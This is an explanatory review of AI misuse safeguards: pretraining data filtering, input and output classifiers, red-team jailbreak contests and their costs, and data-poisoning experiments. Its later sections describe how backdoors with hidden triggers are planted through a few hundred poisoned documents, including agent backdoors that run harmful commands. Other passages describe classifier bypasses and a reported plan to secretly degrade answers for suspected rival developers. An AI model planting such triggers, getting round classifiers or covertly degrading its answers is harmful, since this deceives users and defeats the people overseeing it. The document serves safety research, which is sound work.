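Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, announced the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the company tried to remove the model's ability to find and exploit security flaws while keeping its coding ability. The ability to find and exploit flaws had risen steadily as Moonshot increased its training after pretraining. Moonshot traced the rise to security-related material in its general data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, where training rewards a model for completing tasks. It removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

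Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to write a working exploit. A version trained without the removal solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81.0%. The failure rate doubled, but an attacker who fails on one flaw can try another. According to Baptista (2026), in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*, the new model was still better at this kind of task than its predecessor.

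Maier describes K3.1 Pro as built on the same base as Kimi K3, so it probably inherited whatever security knowledge K3 gained in pretraining. The comparison therefore did not test filtering from the start. The 81% may reflect both that knowledge and general programming skill, and the comparison can't separate the two.

Kimi K3 did well on general benchmarks but less well at hacking, which suggests that the two abilities can vary independently to some extent. In British and American government tests published by NIST, the US standards agency, K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a corporate network, while the most capable US models averaged 28.5.

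One possible explanation, given in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, is that K3 learned largely from the answers of Anthropic's Claude. Claude's classifiers block advanced hacking requests, so K3's training data would have contained few examples of advanced hacking. If this explanation is right, Anthropic's safeguard also filtered the training data of another company's model. K3 may instead have been worse at long, difficult tasks.

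*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026), which describes a method for controlling a model's use of hazardous knowledge, reports the same overlap in cybersecurity. General text was enough to preserve the model's other abilities in biology, but harmless and hazardous knowledge were closer together in cybersecurity. The researchers therefore added about 3,000 harmless security questions to keep the model from refusing too much.

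### Discoveries that no document described

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. If a weakness is new, no document describes it before its discovery, so even a perfect filter for known attacks would have removed nothing relevant.

A developer could remove the mathematics behind cryptography instead. That might prevent some discoveries, but it would also make the model less useful for designing and checking encryption, and for much other mathematics.

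Developers can keep a discovery out of the next model's training data only after someone has made it. Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding their methods, which keeps them out of that data for now. But the two companies made discoveries of this kind separately, so secrecy may only delay a third company from doing the same.

The cleanest way to study what a model can do beyond its data is to cut off its training data at a fixed date. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) present a 13-billion-parameter model trained only on text from before 1931. They showed it a few sample Python programs and tested it on tasks in that language (Boing Boing, *Researchers built a language model that thinks it's still 1930*, 2026). In one task, the model received code that encoded a message with a simple cipher and had to write the code to decode it. Any correct answer had to come from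 the samples and the model's general ability, because its training data predates Python by decades.

Writing a short program from examples is far easier than finding a new weakness in modern cryptography, but the same approach could test for more dangerous abilities. Researchers could train a model on text from before a known discovery and measure how much help it needs to make that discovery.

### What a wide filter costs scientists

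Researchers disagree about whether developers can remove enough biology and chemistry from the training data to prevent misuse without ruining the model for scientific use. Critics of filtering argue that a narrow filter, which removes only text directly about weapons, may have little effect because much of what an attacker needs is ordinary science. A filter wide enough to remove that too would take away knowledge that medical researchers use every day, and an AI agent might still look it up online. If they are right, classifiers may be the better choice for a company that runs its own model.

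Supporters of filtering reply that developers do not yet know how precise a filter can be. O'Brien and colleagues' filter did little harm to general knowledge, and the protein filters did almost no damage to performance outside viruses. Developers can also replace the removed documents with extra text on harmless biology, which may recover some of what was lost.

Glarou and Jaggi measured how poorly their models predicted the correct answers to exam questions. At 1.03 billion parameters, filtering out medical documents raised this error by 1.27 for medicine, 0.44 for biology and 0.03 for general subjects. A test of general knowledge would therefore have missed nearly all the damage to biology, which was about a third of the damage to medicine. Their filter removed 20% of the training text, far more than a filter aimed at weapons would need to remove, so the results indicate which subjects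 to test for damage but not how much damage to expect in practice.

Even a perfectly precise filter can't keep a fact from an attacker without also keeping it from a scientist who needs it. The protein filters seem to remove almost nothing useful because the researchers counted viral proteins as unwanted, but a vaccine developer may want the model mainly for those proteins.

Supporters also suggest making two models. The developer pretrains one on filtered data for general use, then trains a copy on the removed material for vetted scientists. Most people would lose little, since few need advanced virology.

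The protein study suggests that this could work well technically. After the largest filtered model had recovered, the researchers gave it and the unfiltered model the same further training on mutations. The two ended within 0.001 of each other on viral proteins and 0.005 on non-viral ones. Because recovery takes little compute, the filter is weak against an attacker, but the developer can also make a specialist version easily.

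But the two-model plan depends on keeping the specialist version private and choosing its users well. It also doesn't help a developer who finds that even the filtered model is too dangerous, which is the concern with narrow filters. The pretraining experiments can't settle whether narrow filters leave a model too dangerous, because none of them tested a capable agent.

### Restricting the data itself

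An attacker who wants to undo a filter needs the missing data, so another approach is to control who can get it. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues propose this in *Securing dual-use pathogen data of concern* (2026), one of the proposals the protein study considers. Such controls would raise the cost of obtaining the data, the one cost that the protein study's $80 estimate leaves out.

When the study's researchers removed only some viral families from the training data of a 650-million-parameter model, it mostly got worse at those families and stayed about as good at the others. This is somewhat encouraging, because controls on a small set of dangerous families might leave most of virology open, though they would protect only against those families. Wei and colleagues' results suggest that the controls would also have to cover close relatives, since Evo 2 could learn about a missing species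 from others in its genus.

Existing data is the main difficulty. People have already downloaded the public databases, and nobody can recall those copies, just as a developer can't recall released weights. New restrictions should work better on measurements laboratories haven't yet published. They would also slow legitimate researchers, who would have to apply for data they can now download freely.

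Data controls also depend on filters. If an open-weight model has already learned from the restricted data, the attacker doesn't need the data.

Hacking has no comparable dataset to withhold, because ordinary code is widely available and the software industry depends on sharing it. The export controls China proposed in October 2026 target tools instead. According to Baptista, the draft would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools that help find software flaws.

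## Tests of filters on what models are asked and what they answer

A developer that can't remove a model's hacking skill without damaging its programming ability can still use a classifier to screen what people ask and what the model answers. The hacking skill stays in the model, so the classifier has to catch each harmful exchange for as long as the model is in use.

### From written rules to a blocked answer

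*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic builds its classifiers, starting with a "constitution", a list of written rules about what to block and what to allow. The rules on chemical weapons block help with buying or purifying restricted chemicals but allow explanations of school chemistry. Without the rules about what to allow, the classifier would block far too much.

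Next, a language model without the usual refusals writes questions and answers for every category in the rules. The researchers translate and reword these examples, and disguise some with methods attackers are known to use. They also add a large pool of ordinary, harmless requests.

The researchers then fine-tune two language models on the labelled examples. One becomes an input classifier, which checks the user's request, and the other an output classifier, which checks the answer as the main model produces it. After each token, the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. It learns to do this because every partial answer in its training data carries the label of the full answer.

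The last step is to choose a threshold, the score above which the system blocks a request or stops an answer. A lower threshold catches more harmful exchanges but also blocks more harmless ones. Sharma and colleagues tried many pairs of thresholds for the two classifiers and kept the pair that caught the most attacks while staying within fixed limits on false alarms.

The output classifier must act before the harmful part of an answer appears, because the system can't take back text that the user has already seen. A single high score stops the answer, so a long harmless answer gives the classifier more chances to stop it by mistake.

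### False alarms when harmful requests are rare

Suppose a model receives a million requests, 100 of them harmful. Its classifier blocks 95% of the harmful requests and 0.1% of the harmless ones. It therefore blocks 95 harmful requests and about 1,000 harmless ones, so only about 9% of the blocked requests are harmful.

In general, if a share p of requests is harmful, and the classifier catches a share c of those and wrongly flags a share f of the rest, then

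share of alarms that are correct = pc/(pc + (1 − p)f).

A test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests hides this problem. With 1,000 of each, the same classifier would flag 950 harmful requests and one harmless request.

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more harmful requests through. If the false alarm rate fell to 0.02% and the catch rate to 80%, the million requests would produce only 200 false alarms, but 20 harmful requests would get through instead of five.

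A second, more careful check of the flagged requests can remove most of the false alarms. If it confirms 95% of the correct alarms and clears 95% of the false ones, about 90 correct alarms and 50 false ones remain. This assumes that the second check's mistakes are unrelated to the first's.

Air cleaners don't face this trade-off, because nobody minds if a filter also captures harmless dust.

### The first large test

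Sharma and colleagues tested an early version of their system by inviting 405 people to attack it, offering up to $15,000 for a successful attack. They estimate that 183 took an active part. The participants tried to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with both classifiers switched on, to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers estimate that participants spent about 4,720 hours in total (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), so they describe the effort as more than 3,000 hours.

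To judge whether an attack had succeeded, the researchers listed the key points in an unguarded model's answers to each question. An attack succeeded on a question if the answer earned at least half the unguarded model's average score. A universal jailbreak had to succeed on all ten questions.

None of the 113 submitted reports did so, although nine succeeded on more than six questions. When the researchers required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report succeeded on more than five questions, and the best participant managed six across all their reports.

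These scores are only a rough measure of danger. In many of the best reports, participants exploited the grading system, and the researchers believe the answers were much less useful than one would expect from the scores. But participants earned their reward for answers with half the detail, so they had little reason to look for a more powerful attack.

Sharma and colleagues also estimated what the result might mean for a project with many steps. They assumed that an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, based on the best participant's six out of ten. For a ten-step project, the chance of getting all ten answers is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. This assumes that the steps are independent, but an attack that works on one question may well work on the next. The researchers offer the calculation only as an illustration.

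The test's main weakness is that this early system refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. An air filter has a similar problem when it is so dense that the fan can barely push air through it.

The researchers then built a more practical version that covered only chemical weapons. It raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. In automated tests, it blocked 95% of attacks, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. But the human attackers had spent their thousands of hours on the strict prototype. The study's evidence is therefore strong for the prototype, which was too restrictive to use, but weaker for the practical version.

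The contest also exposed a fault outside the classifiers. One report seemed to succeed on every question, but only because a software error let through up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. Air can similarly leak around a badly fitted filter in a building.

### A cheaper successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's next design, which checks each answer together with the request that led to it. The earlier output classifier checked only the answer, and some answers look harmless without the question.

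Reading both the question and the answer took 50% more computation than the older system, so the researchers added a simpler first check. This check, called a linear probe, is a formula that computes a score from numbers the main model already produces while writing an answer. For one open-weight model, the researchers calculate that a probe would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

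The probe checks every exchange and sends suspicious ones, about 5.5% of traffic, to a separate classifier. The system then combines the scores from both. Many false alarms from the probe are acceptable because it doesn't block exchanges itself.

Cunningham and colleagues paid people to attack four versions, using eight questions. They counted an attack as high-risk if it succeeded on more than five of the questions.

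| System | Attempts | High-risk attacks found | Computing cost (older system = 100) | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 695,000 | 13 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Request and answer read together | 226,000 | 2 | 150 | 0.038% |
| With a smaller classifier as first check | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| With a probe as first check | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The fall in cost is large and clear, but the improvement in security is less certain because the attackers found so few high-risk attacks. If the first and last systems were equally vulnerable, a result at least this favourable to the last one would occur about 15% of the time. Attackers found eight high-risk attacks in 993,000 attempts against the three newer systems combined, which is better evidence that the new approach helps. The questions and rewards also changed between some of the tests, so the comparison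 is not exact.

Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported. Most of that reduction probably did not come from the new design, because the older design refused only 0.073% in Cunningham and colleagues' own comparison.

Getting past a classifier can also make the model less useful. When the researchers tried two attacks on Claude Opus 4, its accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74% to 32% with one attack and to 49% with the other. An attacker may therefore get an unreliable answer. The large difference between the two attacks suggests that others could reduce accuracy less, so developers can't count on this effect.

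### What real traffic showed about nuclear questions

Anthropic built another classifier with the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. The NNSA couldn't share classified information and Anthropic couldn't share users' conversations, so they tested the classifier on hundreds of synthetic prompts. It detected 94.8% of the prompts about nuclear weapons and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct.

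These figures also imply that about 73% of the test prompts were harmful, since every error was a missed harmful prompt, and the errors made up 5.2% of harmful prompts but 3.8% of all prompts. A test with 400 prompts would therefore have included only about 110 harmless ones. Finding no false alarms among 110 prompts is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true false alarm rate of up to about 2.7%, or 270 false alarms in every 10,000 harmless conversations about nuclear subjects.

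Anthropic took the test as a sign that the classifier would not flag legitimate discussions. Anthropic then ran the classifier on part of Claude's real traffic. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier flagged conversations that were only about those events. The synthetic prompts had been clearly harmful or clearly harmless, but many real conversations fell in between. Anthropic's pretraining filter had a similar problem because real documents were less clear-cut than synthetic ones.

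A second step corrected these mistakes by reviewing several flagged conversations together for more context. Such a review can prevent wrongful bans, but it happens too late to stop the model from answering someone who is misusing it.

The classifier also flagged harmful test prompts from Anthropic employees who didn't know it was running. This was a better test than the synthetic prompts because the employees hadn't written their prompts with the classifier in mind.

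### Sending risky requests to a weaker model

A classifier can send a flagged request to a less capable model instead of blocking it. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (collecting a model's answers to train another model). At launch, Claude Opus 4.8 answered the requests they flagged. As a result, Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks, according to Anthropic, even though the underlying model is far stronger.

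Rerouting flagged requests to a weaker model makes false alarms less disruptive, because the user still gets an answer. But it also limits how much protection a better classifier can provide. Suppose the strong model would give an attacker 100 units of help and the weaker one 30. If the classifier catches 95% of harmful requests, the average help is 0.95 × 30 + 0.05 × 100 = 33.5 units. Raising the catch rate to 99% lowers this only to 30.7. Almost all the remaining risk then comes from the weaker model, so the company also has to consider that model's safeguards.

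Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers to flag many probably harmless requests, which it calls a safety margin. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that even the question "What is protein?" brought in the weaker model. The newsletter also describes a plan to secretly lower the quality of answers when someone seemed to be developing a rival model. After strong criticism, Anthropic made the switch visible. Visibility matters for accuracy as well as trust, because users can't report false alarms they don't know about.

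Even this wide margin did not prevent a bypass. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to show how to exploit a flaw. On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone. Anthropic considered the bypass minor because its tests showed that weaker models could produce the same results.

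Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks this technique more than 99% of the time, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. The classifier also flagged harmless coding requests more often. According to Anthropic, researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. The company still considers it "probably impossible" to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks.

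In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported that about 85% fewer biology requests went to the weaker model, by then Opus 5. The company had rewritten the rules to describe harmless uses in more detail and retrained the classifier. This can be better than raising the threshold, because a classifier that more accurately separates harmful from harmless requests can reduce false alarms without missing more attacks. Anthropic checked that the new version still generally caught harmful requests, but the announcement gives no catch rate, so outsiders can't tell whether the change reduced protection, or by how much.

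Professional biologists gained little. Fable 5 still sent questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker model. A wide data filter has the same dual-use problem, but a company can relax a classifier for a trusted laboratory without training another model.

The system card for a later model, Fable 5.1, describes the same trade-off. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for cybersecurity because the model was more capable, yet reports fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch. Anthropic found no evidence of a jailbreak at its highest severity level.

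### How long safeguards last against outside testers

Independent testers measure safeguards in different ways, so their results are not directly comparable.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, measures how long the institute's experts need to find a universal jailbreak. They had found one in every system they had tested. They needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness in one system, but more than seven hours and a new attack for another released six months later. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer.

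Those seven hours were for biological misuse, which companies defend against most heavily. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk the same month, Davies (2025) compared five hours for biological misuse with 10 minutes for other harmful content. More capable models were not reliably safer. In data from a public contest, capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks. The institute thinks the effort a company puts into its safeguards matters much more.

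FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, instead estimates what an attack costs. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026) reported tests of four leading models with an automated toolkit that combines common attack techniques. The testers counted an attack as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. Finding a universal attack cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The testers found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimate that finding one this way would probably cost more than $14,000.

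The difference between companies is large, but $14,000 is not much for a determined group. It is less than half the $30,000 that Clymer and colleagues allowed the novices in their model. FAR.AI's figures are also for an attacker who puts in little effort. For some models, expert help increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold.

The most recent figures, from the testing company Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, give the chance that a single attempt succeeds. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, it is 1.4% for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological weapons. For Gemini 4 Neon, released the same month, it is 5.7% and 6.2%.

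Gray Swan also held a public contest that month, in which 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models. Of those messages, 2.8% succeeded. The average participant sent about 1,260 messages. If every message had a 2.8% chance of success, almost anyone who sent that many would have succeeded at least once, but only 26% of participants did. Some people probably sent just a few messages, but skill must also have made a large difference. The average success rate is therefore a poor measure of what the best attackers can do.

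None of these measures counts wrongful refusals, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on all three tests. In December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that scores models on both answering harmless requests and refusing harmful ones.

### What a test without failures can prove

As in tests of tamper resistance, a successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but failed attacks are much weaker evidence that none does. If testers make n independent attempts and none succeeds, they can be 95% confident that the chance of success per attempt is below about 3/n. After 198,000 failures, that limit would be about one in 66,000. But the calculation applies only to attempts like the ones they made, so it does not limit the chance that a new kind of attack would succeed.

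In a contest, paid participants made 569,000 attempts against a version of one of Anthropic's systems that uses a smaller classifier as its first check, and found no universal jailbreak. Experts outside the contest then found several, though Cunningham and colleagues note that this took substantial effort and automated tools. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute introduced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

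An air filter's rating is more dependable than a classifier's catch rate, because particles don't adapt to the filter. A classifier's catch rate against past attacks is useful evidence of how it will perform against new ones, but new attackers can study those results and adapt.

FAR.AI accounts for this in its minimum standard for safeguards. According to *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the technical report behind its tests, a system that fails the standard certainly falls short of the best current protection, while one that passes may still be insecure. Buyers and regulators can therefore use the tests to reject a weak system, but not to certify that a system is secure.

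Repeated testing is still valuable because the developer can fix each weakness that testers find, and the time or money needed to find the next one shows whether attacks are becoming harder.

### Traffic that never reaches the filter

Like an air cleaner, a classifier needs coverage as well as efficiency. If attackers don't change their behaviour,

share of harmful requests blocked = share the classifier checks × share of those it catches.

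Anthropic's nuclear classifier detected 94.8% of harmful prompts in a test, but it monitored only part of the traffic. If it checked half of all conversations, it would catch about 47% of the harmful ones. Raising the detection rate to 99% would increase this only to about 50%, while checking every conversation would increase it to about 95%.

When people run downloaded copies of an open-weight model, filters may check none of the prompts or answers, and the model's built-in refusals are often weak as well. In May 2026, FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* found that attackers with little skill could get past the built-in safeguards of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, 98 to 100% of the time.

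There is already evidence that people use this gap. According to Bengio and colleagues, modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Better classifiers on private image services would not affect those models.

The UK AI Security Institute found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro and another open-weight model were about as good at cybersecurity tasks as private models released four to seven months earlier. A classifier on the leading private models may therefore keep a new hacking ability out of most people's reach for only a few months. The institute argues in its trends report that even a temporary delay is useful, because defenders can strengthen their systems before attackers get the same tools.

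## Experiments on diluting harmful data in a training set

No filter removes every harmful document from a training set. A developer might hope that the documents it misses do little damage because the model trains on so much other data, just as a small leak matters less in a large hall.

Suppose a training set contains n harmful documents and N harmless ones. The harmful share is n/(n + N). If n is much smaller than N, doubling N roughly halves the share but leaves the count, n, unchanged. Adding harmless text therefore reduces the damage if it depends on the share, but not if it depends on the count.

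The physics of indoor air gives little reason to expect dilution to work on training data. A person breathes the same volume of air in a large room as in a small one, so a lower concentration means a smaller dose. But a model trains on the whole dataset, including every harmful document, as if an occupant had to breathe all the air in the building. Extra harmless text can help only indirectly, for instance if the model forgets the harmful text while training on the rest.

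Adding harmful text to a fixed dataset raises both the amount of harmful text and its share of the data, so many experiments can't separate the effects of the two. The clearest test keeps the harmful documents the same and changes the amount of harmless text.

### Planted behaviours

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested dilution on a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the model's input contains a particular phrase (the trigger). Developers collect much of their training data from the public web, where an attacker could try to plant documents that create a backdoor. In the main experiment, the backdoored model wrote gibberish after the trigger and behaved normally otherwise.

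The researchers pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, planting 100, 250 or 500 documents in the training data. Each model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so larger models trained on more text. The backdoor failed with 100 planted documents but worked at every model size with 250.

| | Smallest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 600 million | 13 billion |
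| Training tokens | 12 billion | 260 billion |
| Tokens in 250 planted documents | 420,000 | 420,000 |
| Planted share of tokens | 0.0035% | 0.00016% |
| Did the backdoor work? | Yes | Yes |

The documents' share of the training set fell by a factor of about 22, but the effect persisted. If that share had determined the outcome, and the smallest model had needed just over 100 documents, the largest would have needed about 2,200.

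The researchers call the required number "near-constant", but they tried only three counts, so the minimum could have risen from just over 100 to 250 undetected. Larger models also learn more from each example, which could have hidden some benefit from dilution. To check this, they trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text. The backdoor was about equally effective despite the fourfold difference.

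Fine-tuning gave a similar result. The team trained an 8-billion-parameter model to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of planted examples, even when the harmless data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

Harmless text did help when it came after the planted documents. In a separate experiment, the trigger made a model switch from English to German, and this behaviour slowly faded when the researchers continued pretraining without more planted documents. They did not test whether backdoors planted in pretraining survive the later training stages that turn a model into an assistant.

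*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a more complex behaviour, in which an agent runs a harmful command. The behaviour survived later training, but a few hundred documents may not be enough to make it reliable. With 2,500 planted documents, a 4-billion-parameter model ran the command at least once in 32 tries on only 1.4% of prompts. With 200 times as many, it did so on 20%. These are single runs, and all used the same amount of text, so the number of planted documents and their share of the training data changed together. The number required probably depends on the behaviour, and 250 is not a general threshold.

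It also matters how many planted documents reach the final dataset. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 0.13% of attempts to plant text on web pages get that far. Hu and colleagues still doubt that data filters can catch enough of what remains. They consider it more practical to check an agent's actions before they run, which is a form of filtration, even though the problem begins in the training data.

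### When harmless examples strengthen the effect

Dilution can even backfire. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists written for other users without the German instruction, the fine-tuned model answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English.

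This is probably because the extra lists provide a contrast. In the first dataset, the number task and the name Michael always occur together, so nothing indicates which of them goes with German. The extra lists contain the same task without the name or the influence of the German instruction, which leaves the name as the explanation.

The researchers describe this with a simple statistical model. The fraction of the trait that the trained model shows when it sees the trigger is

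L = 1/(1 + c/n + c/(a + qm)),

where n is the number of planted examples and m the number of clean ones. The match q runs from 0, for unrelated clean examples, to 1, for the same task without the trigger. The constants a and c represent the model's resistance to changing its response to the task and to the trigger. With the researchers' illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, and with n = 5,000 and q = 1, L is 3% without clean examples, 63% with 5,000 and 76% with 100,000. If q = 0, it stays at 3% however much clean data there is. If n is only 100, L can never exceed about 6%, so a minimum count remains.

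About 500 planted lists among 100,000 clean ones were enough to produce the effect, and replacing all the clean lists with general instructions removed it. Clarke and colleagues also repeated the earlier experiment in which old bird names made a model behave as if it came from the 19th century. With 600 old names, at most 10% of answers showed the 19th-century persona. Adding 20,000 examples of modern bird names raised this to more than 70% when the trigger was present.

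The researchers fine-tuned small models and did not test pretraining. Clarke and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which clean data did weaken a planted behaviour. In one, replacing a quarter of the training data with clean examples nearly eliminated the behaviour. But their own results still show that a developer can't judge a batch of documents safe by training a model on that batch alone, because it may have a different effect in the full dataset.

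### Memorised passages and facts

Dilution works better against memorisation. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted the same book passages, biographies and test questions into datasets of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens. Each text appeared between one and 256 times. The inserted material made up 0.08% of the smaller dataset and 0.016% of the larger one. At the same number of repetitions, 8-billion-parameter models memorised less from the larger dataset on nearly every test.

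Timing also affected memorisation. When the researchers inserted the texts only during the first quarter of training, a 1-billion-parameter model no longer showed signs of having memorised them at the end. When they inserted the texts only during the last quarter, the model memorised more than when they spread them throughout. The team therefore recommends diluting sensitive text and placing it early in training. However, its tests give only a lower bound on memorisation, so a model may still retain traces of text that it seems to have forgotten.

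The protection is also incomplete. On some tests, a single copy of a question among 100 billion tokens was enough to raise a model's accuracy. Larger models needed fewer repetitions, which matters because developers usually increase model size and dataset size together.

In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) found that a dataset's share of the training text had an even stronger effect. They mixed biographies of 320,000 invented people with ordinary web text and tested whether models could recall details such as a person's birthplace. When biographies made up 20% of the text, a 70-million-parameter model learned almost none of them, even after seeing each about 3,000 times. Accuracy began to rise steadily only once the share exceeded about 30%.

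Their explanation is that a small model has limited room and stores whatever improves its predictions most. If biographies are rare enough, storing common patterns in web text helps more, and repeating the biographies further doesn't change that. Above a critical share, the biographies become worth storing.

The critical share falls as models grow, so a small model may fail to learn rare dangerous knowledge that a large one would learn from the same mixture. This is another reason for caution about pretraining experiments on small models, which may lack that knowledge partly because of their limited capacity.

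How often each fact appears matters, as well as the subject's total share of the training data. Gu and colleagues also reduced the number of biographies while holding their total share constant, so each one appeared more often, and models memorised more biographies overall. By the same reasoning, a few dangerous facts repeated in many documents could be easier to learn than a larger body of knowledge in which each fact appears once.

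### Toxic text and later correction

Toxic language poses a different problem, because a developer can train a model to avoid it after pretraining. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, asked whether some exposure during pretraining makes that later training easier. They pretrained 1-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of clean web text plus posts from 4chan, an online forum known for abusive content. 4chan's share of the training data ranged from 0 to 25%.

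Without correction, the models generally became more toxic as the share rose to 20%. The researchers then applied steering, which shifts some of a model's internal numbers away from a direction associated with toxicity while the model writes. Steering worked best at a share of about 10%. In the table, toxicity runs from 0 to 100, and the loss in brackets measures how badly the model predicts ordinary text.

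| Pretraining data | No steering | Weak steering | Strong steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text only | 41.4 (2.60) | 36.3 (2.63) | 19.8 (2.88) |
| 10% forum posts | 49.5 (2.62) | 16.3 (2.65) | 2.6 (3.23) |

In the most useful comparison, the exposed model with weak steering was less toxic than the clean model with strong steering, and it predicted ordinary text better. Strong steering almost eliminated the exposed model's toxicity but made its predictions considerably worse.

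Li and colleagues found that the exposed model represented toxicity more distinctly, so steering could target it with less damage to other abilities. A method that trains models on preferred answers also worked better after exposure, lowering toxicity to 27.5 instead of 38.9. Exposure helped little when models were fine-tuned on examples of good answers, where toxicity was 37.6 with exposure and 39.3 without it.

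This benefit depends on someone applying the steering. A person running an open-weight model can leave it out, and would then have a more toxic model than if the developer had trained it only on clean text. The finding is therefore more useful to a company that runs its own model than to one that releases the weights.

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) also found that removing harmful text could make a model more vulnerable to attacks. They pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models, taught them to refuse harmful requests, and then fine-tuned them on harmless maths problems to see whether the refusals lasted. Attacks succeeded 38.8% of the time against the model trained on unfiltered text and 43.8% against the one trained only on the safest text.

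Adding new material worked better. Adding versions of harmful pages rewritten to explain the risks lowered the success rate to 33.6%. Adding dialogues in which an assistant refuses harmful requests lowered it to 25.1%, and adding lessons about why the requests are harmful lowered it to 20.0%. Because the added text addressed the harmful subjects directly, the improvement is evidence for teaching a model how to respond, not for diluting harmful data with unrelated text.

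Rathi and Radford found the opposite for filtered knowledge. Models trained with medical tokens removed learned to refuse medical questions better than unfiltered models did. The two findings are compatible if a model needs to recognise toxicity to keep it out of its own writing, but can decline a medical question just by recognising the subject. Developers may therefore have good reason to keep some abusive text in the training set while removing instructions for making a weapon.

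Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much worse models became at predicting clean text as the share ε of randomly corrupted training data rose. The damage followed a power law, approximately Cε^a, where C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. If a were 0.8, for example, halving the corrupted share would reduce the damage by 43%. The compared models trained on equal amounts of text, so this result also can't show whether the damage depends on the share of corrupted text or the total amount.

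### From planted behaviours to dangerous knowledge

Of these effects, only planted behaviours clearly depended on the number of relevant examples in the training set, and some of those also depended on the surrounding data. Memorisation depended on the examples' share of the training set, although repetition and model size also mattered. Toxicity and general quality worsened as harmful or corrupted text increased, but the experiments varied its share and count together, so they don't show which mattered.

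Dangerous knowledge, such as virology, is probably more like the memorised facts than the backdoors. All 250 of Souly and colleagues' documents taught the model to respond to the same trigger with gibberish, which takes no expertise, and the rest of the training data gave it little reason to respond differently. Knowledge of virology consists of many facts that a model must recall and combine, and it is spread across far more documents. The strong filter that O'Brien and colleagues tested removed 8.42% of pretraining documents, which would be about 8.4 million in a dataset of 100 million. Many of those were harmless, but the relevant ones would probably still far outnumber 250.

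Harmless text may also help a model learn dangerous knowledge. Adding a microbiology textbook to a dataset reduces the share of dangerous papers, but the textbook also explains the terms and methods those papers use. Opening a window to dilute indoor pollutants has no such side effect. None of these dilution experiments measured this effect, because they used invented biographies, triggers or abusive posts instead of dangerous science.

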